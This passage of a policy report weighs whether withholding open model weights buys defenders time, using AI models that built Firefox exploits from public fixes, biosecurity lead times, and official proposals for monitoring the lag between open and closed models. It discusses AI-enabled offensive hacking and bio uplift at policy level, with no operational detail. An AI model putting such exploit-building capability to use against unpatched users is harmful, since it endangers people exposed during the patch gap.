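Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that human experts can discover and Mythos Preview can't, and it argued that defenders could finally win if they found all the flaws first. In the autumn, an open model found a serious flaw in Firefox that this work had missed or that newer code had introduced.

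#### Fixes that attackers can read

A company can finish repairing old flaws, but each new fix starts another race to update users before attackers exploit the flaw. Open-source code is public, so a fix can be visible before the update reaches users. Security specialists call this interval the *patch gap*.

Epoch used GLM-5.3 to exploit this gap in its $1,000 attacks on six Firefox releases. The model needed 12 to 48 hours for each, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview could already do similar work. Anthropic reports that the model built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Since the autumn, anyone has been able to download a model that can do this.

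Two details limit what the Epoch result shows. All six attacks depended on the same previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October after Epoch reported it, so the six successes are closer to one lucky find used six times than to six separate finds. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. A browser with stronger defences can still withstand this model, though probably not every later one.

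The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and a user installing it. During that gap, the user is vulnerable once an attacker has built an exploit. When building one depended on a few scarce experts, it often took longer than the patch gap. Now it can take two days or less. If a fix is visible for a week before release and a user takes another week to install it, an exploit built that quickly leaves the user vulnerable for at least 12 of the 14 days.

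Many users are much slower to install fixes. A 2019 US directive gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some people update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Older security cameras, door controls and heating systems rarely get updates, and owners often don't know which of them are connected to a network, an expert told SecureWorld.

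For these owners A is years long, so a buffer of four to eight months is only a partial help at best. For a company like Mozilla, further progress depends on shortening P. According to Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Mozilla said on 29 October that it would schedule fixes for different layers of the browser's defences so that attackers are less likely to see them at the same time. It already withholds some of the tests that accompany a fix until users have the update. These measures work against every attacker, whichever model they use, and don't require export controls.

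### Biology and the years that countermeasures take

In biology, A is much longer, and work on some defences cannot start until after an attack. Nobody can use the buffer to make a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker has not yet chosen. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines 11 months later. This was by far the fastest development of a vaccine for a new disease, and it drew on years of research into related viruses.

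The buffer is useful mainly for defences that work against many pathogens, like most of those Toner suggests. The table compares real lead times with two delays. The first is eight months, the lag CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in general ability, used here because published measurements of the lag in biology are scarce. The second adds 12 months, the lower end of the delay that many supporters of nonproliferation have in mind.

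| Defence | Lead time | Covered by 8 months | Covered by 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule on screening DNA orders | 18 months (United States, October 2023 to April 2025) | 44% | All of it |
| A vaccine for a pathogen already in circulation | 11 months (Covid-19) | None, because work starts after the attack | None |
| A new vaccine, from first patent to approval | About 16 years (Ebola, 2003 to 2019) | 4% | 10% |

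Even the first row is optimistic. The American screening rules covered only buyers with federal research funding, and in May 2025, days after the rules were due to take effect, the Trump administration ordered a rewrite. A screening rule can also be in force for years before every supplier follows it.

Forecasting has helped less in biology than it might have. Early in 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer had begun. If closed models reached that ability by mid-2025 and open models followed four to ten months later, the buffer would have ended between late 2025 and spring 2026, with most of the defences on her list unfinished. These dates are very uncertain because the general lag between closed and open models may not hold for biology.

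By the test, a control here nearly always helps only partially, but partial help can still be very valuable when one successful attack would be a catastrophe. If the chance of a successful attack were one in 1,000 for each month that the ability is available and the defences are not ready, a 12-month delay would avert about a 1.2 percent chance of a successful attack. If such an attack killed ten million people, the delay would save 120,000 lives in expectation. The monthly chance and the death toll are both invented, and the expected number of lives saved scales directly with each. Hospitals and browser makers, by contrast, can recover from most successful attacks and learn from them.

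A control adds the 12 months only if it binds every developer near the frontier, which no single government can currently do. The United States and China could do it together, since between them they have jurisdiction over nearly all of those developers. Each would have to believe that the other's companies would keep their weights private, but this is easier to check than most arms-control promises because anyone can see when weights are published.

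### What officials and researchers have proposed to watch

The best-known official proposal came in July 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Its report on models with widely available weights concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on a set of risks, check it against indicators with thresholds agreed in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed. It wanted officials to judge the *marginal risk*, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and other technology already pose.

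The NTIA approach leaves the hardest part, choosing the thresholds, for later. Marginal risk also depends on when officials assess it. The first open model that can help a novice with a pathogen has a large marginal risk, but the second has almost none because attackers can already use the first. A government that compares each release only with what is already available could approve a long series of releases that each add little risk, and end up accepting a total risk that it would have refused in a single release.

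Pilz and colleagues argued in 2023 that the time between a large developer discovering a harmful ability and malicious actors gaining it determines how well society can respond. They recommended that governments get information from the largest developers early and watch for abilities that favour attackers so heavily that better models are no defence. They thought such abilities might justify restrictions on their spread. In the terms of the test, A has no upper limit in these cases.

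AISI has come closest to estimating the length of the buffer. It treats its measured gap of four to seven months as the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare. CAISI measures the gap separately for different kinds of ability, which is better than a single figure because an open model can be closer to the leading models in hacking than overall.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several tiers of release, with a developer opening a model further only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. The paper notes that no common standard exists, so a model that one company considers too dangerous to publish can come out a few weeks later from another. The voluntary review that the White House set up in 2026 has the same gap, since it covers certain closed models but, according to The Next Web, not open ones so far.

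These indicators all concern the models, and none measures A, although A would be fairly easy to measure for software. Officials could count the days until nine in ten machines have a given fix, separately for browsers, hospital equipment and power-grid controls. If the figure for hospitals were 300 days and the lag 150, closing the gap would require a lag 150 days longer or hospitals that install fixes 150 days sooner.

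### Signals that mislead, and in which direction

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. A review found that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security. In separate tests, the model reproduced memorised code even when told not to. Irregular saw the same thing in closed models, so the effect on the lag is unclear, but the scores overstate how well any of these models would do on unfamiliar software.

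Developers' choices can distort the lag too. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Chinese companies began releasing models with weaker hacking skills in November 2026, after Beijing proposed banning exports of some AI attack tools. Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship without publishing the weights. The measured lag in hacking should therefore grow in 2027. For Washington, that would be a rise in N, not in D. The growth may be partly an illusion, because anyone with the weights might be able to restore some of the missing skill with further training.

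| Signal | What can distort it | How it makes denial look |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on public tests | Developers tune open models to the tests | More futile than it is |
| A match on one measure | Models may differ widely on related skills | More futile than it is |
| Scores near a test's maximum | The leaders have no room to show their lead | More futile than it is |
| Lag counted from public release | Companies use closed models privately for months first | More futile than it is |
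| Price per token | A single seller can cut its price and still refuse customers | More futile than it is |
| Open models' scores with a standard set-up | Testers may not get the best out of them, as AISI acknowledges | More effective than it is |
| Fewer or weaker open releases | Companies or Beijing hold models back for their own reasons | More effective than it is |
| Number of published fixes | Many users have not installed them | Less necessary than it is |
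| Few known attacks | Victims may not notice, and attackers take time to adopt new tools | Less necessary than it is |

The last signal, reports of attackers using open models, is the slowest. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence that attackers use open models, but not of how much the model helped them. An official who waited for such reports would act only after the buffer had ended.
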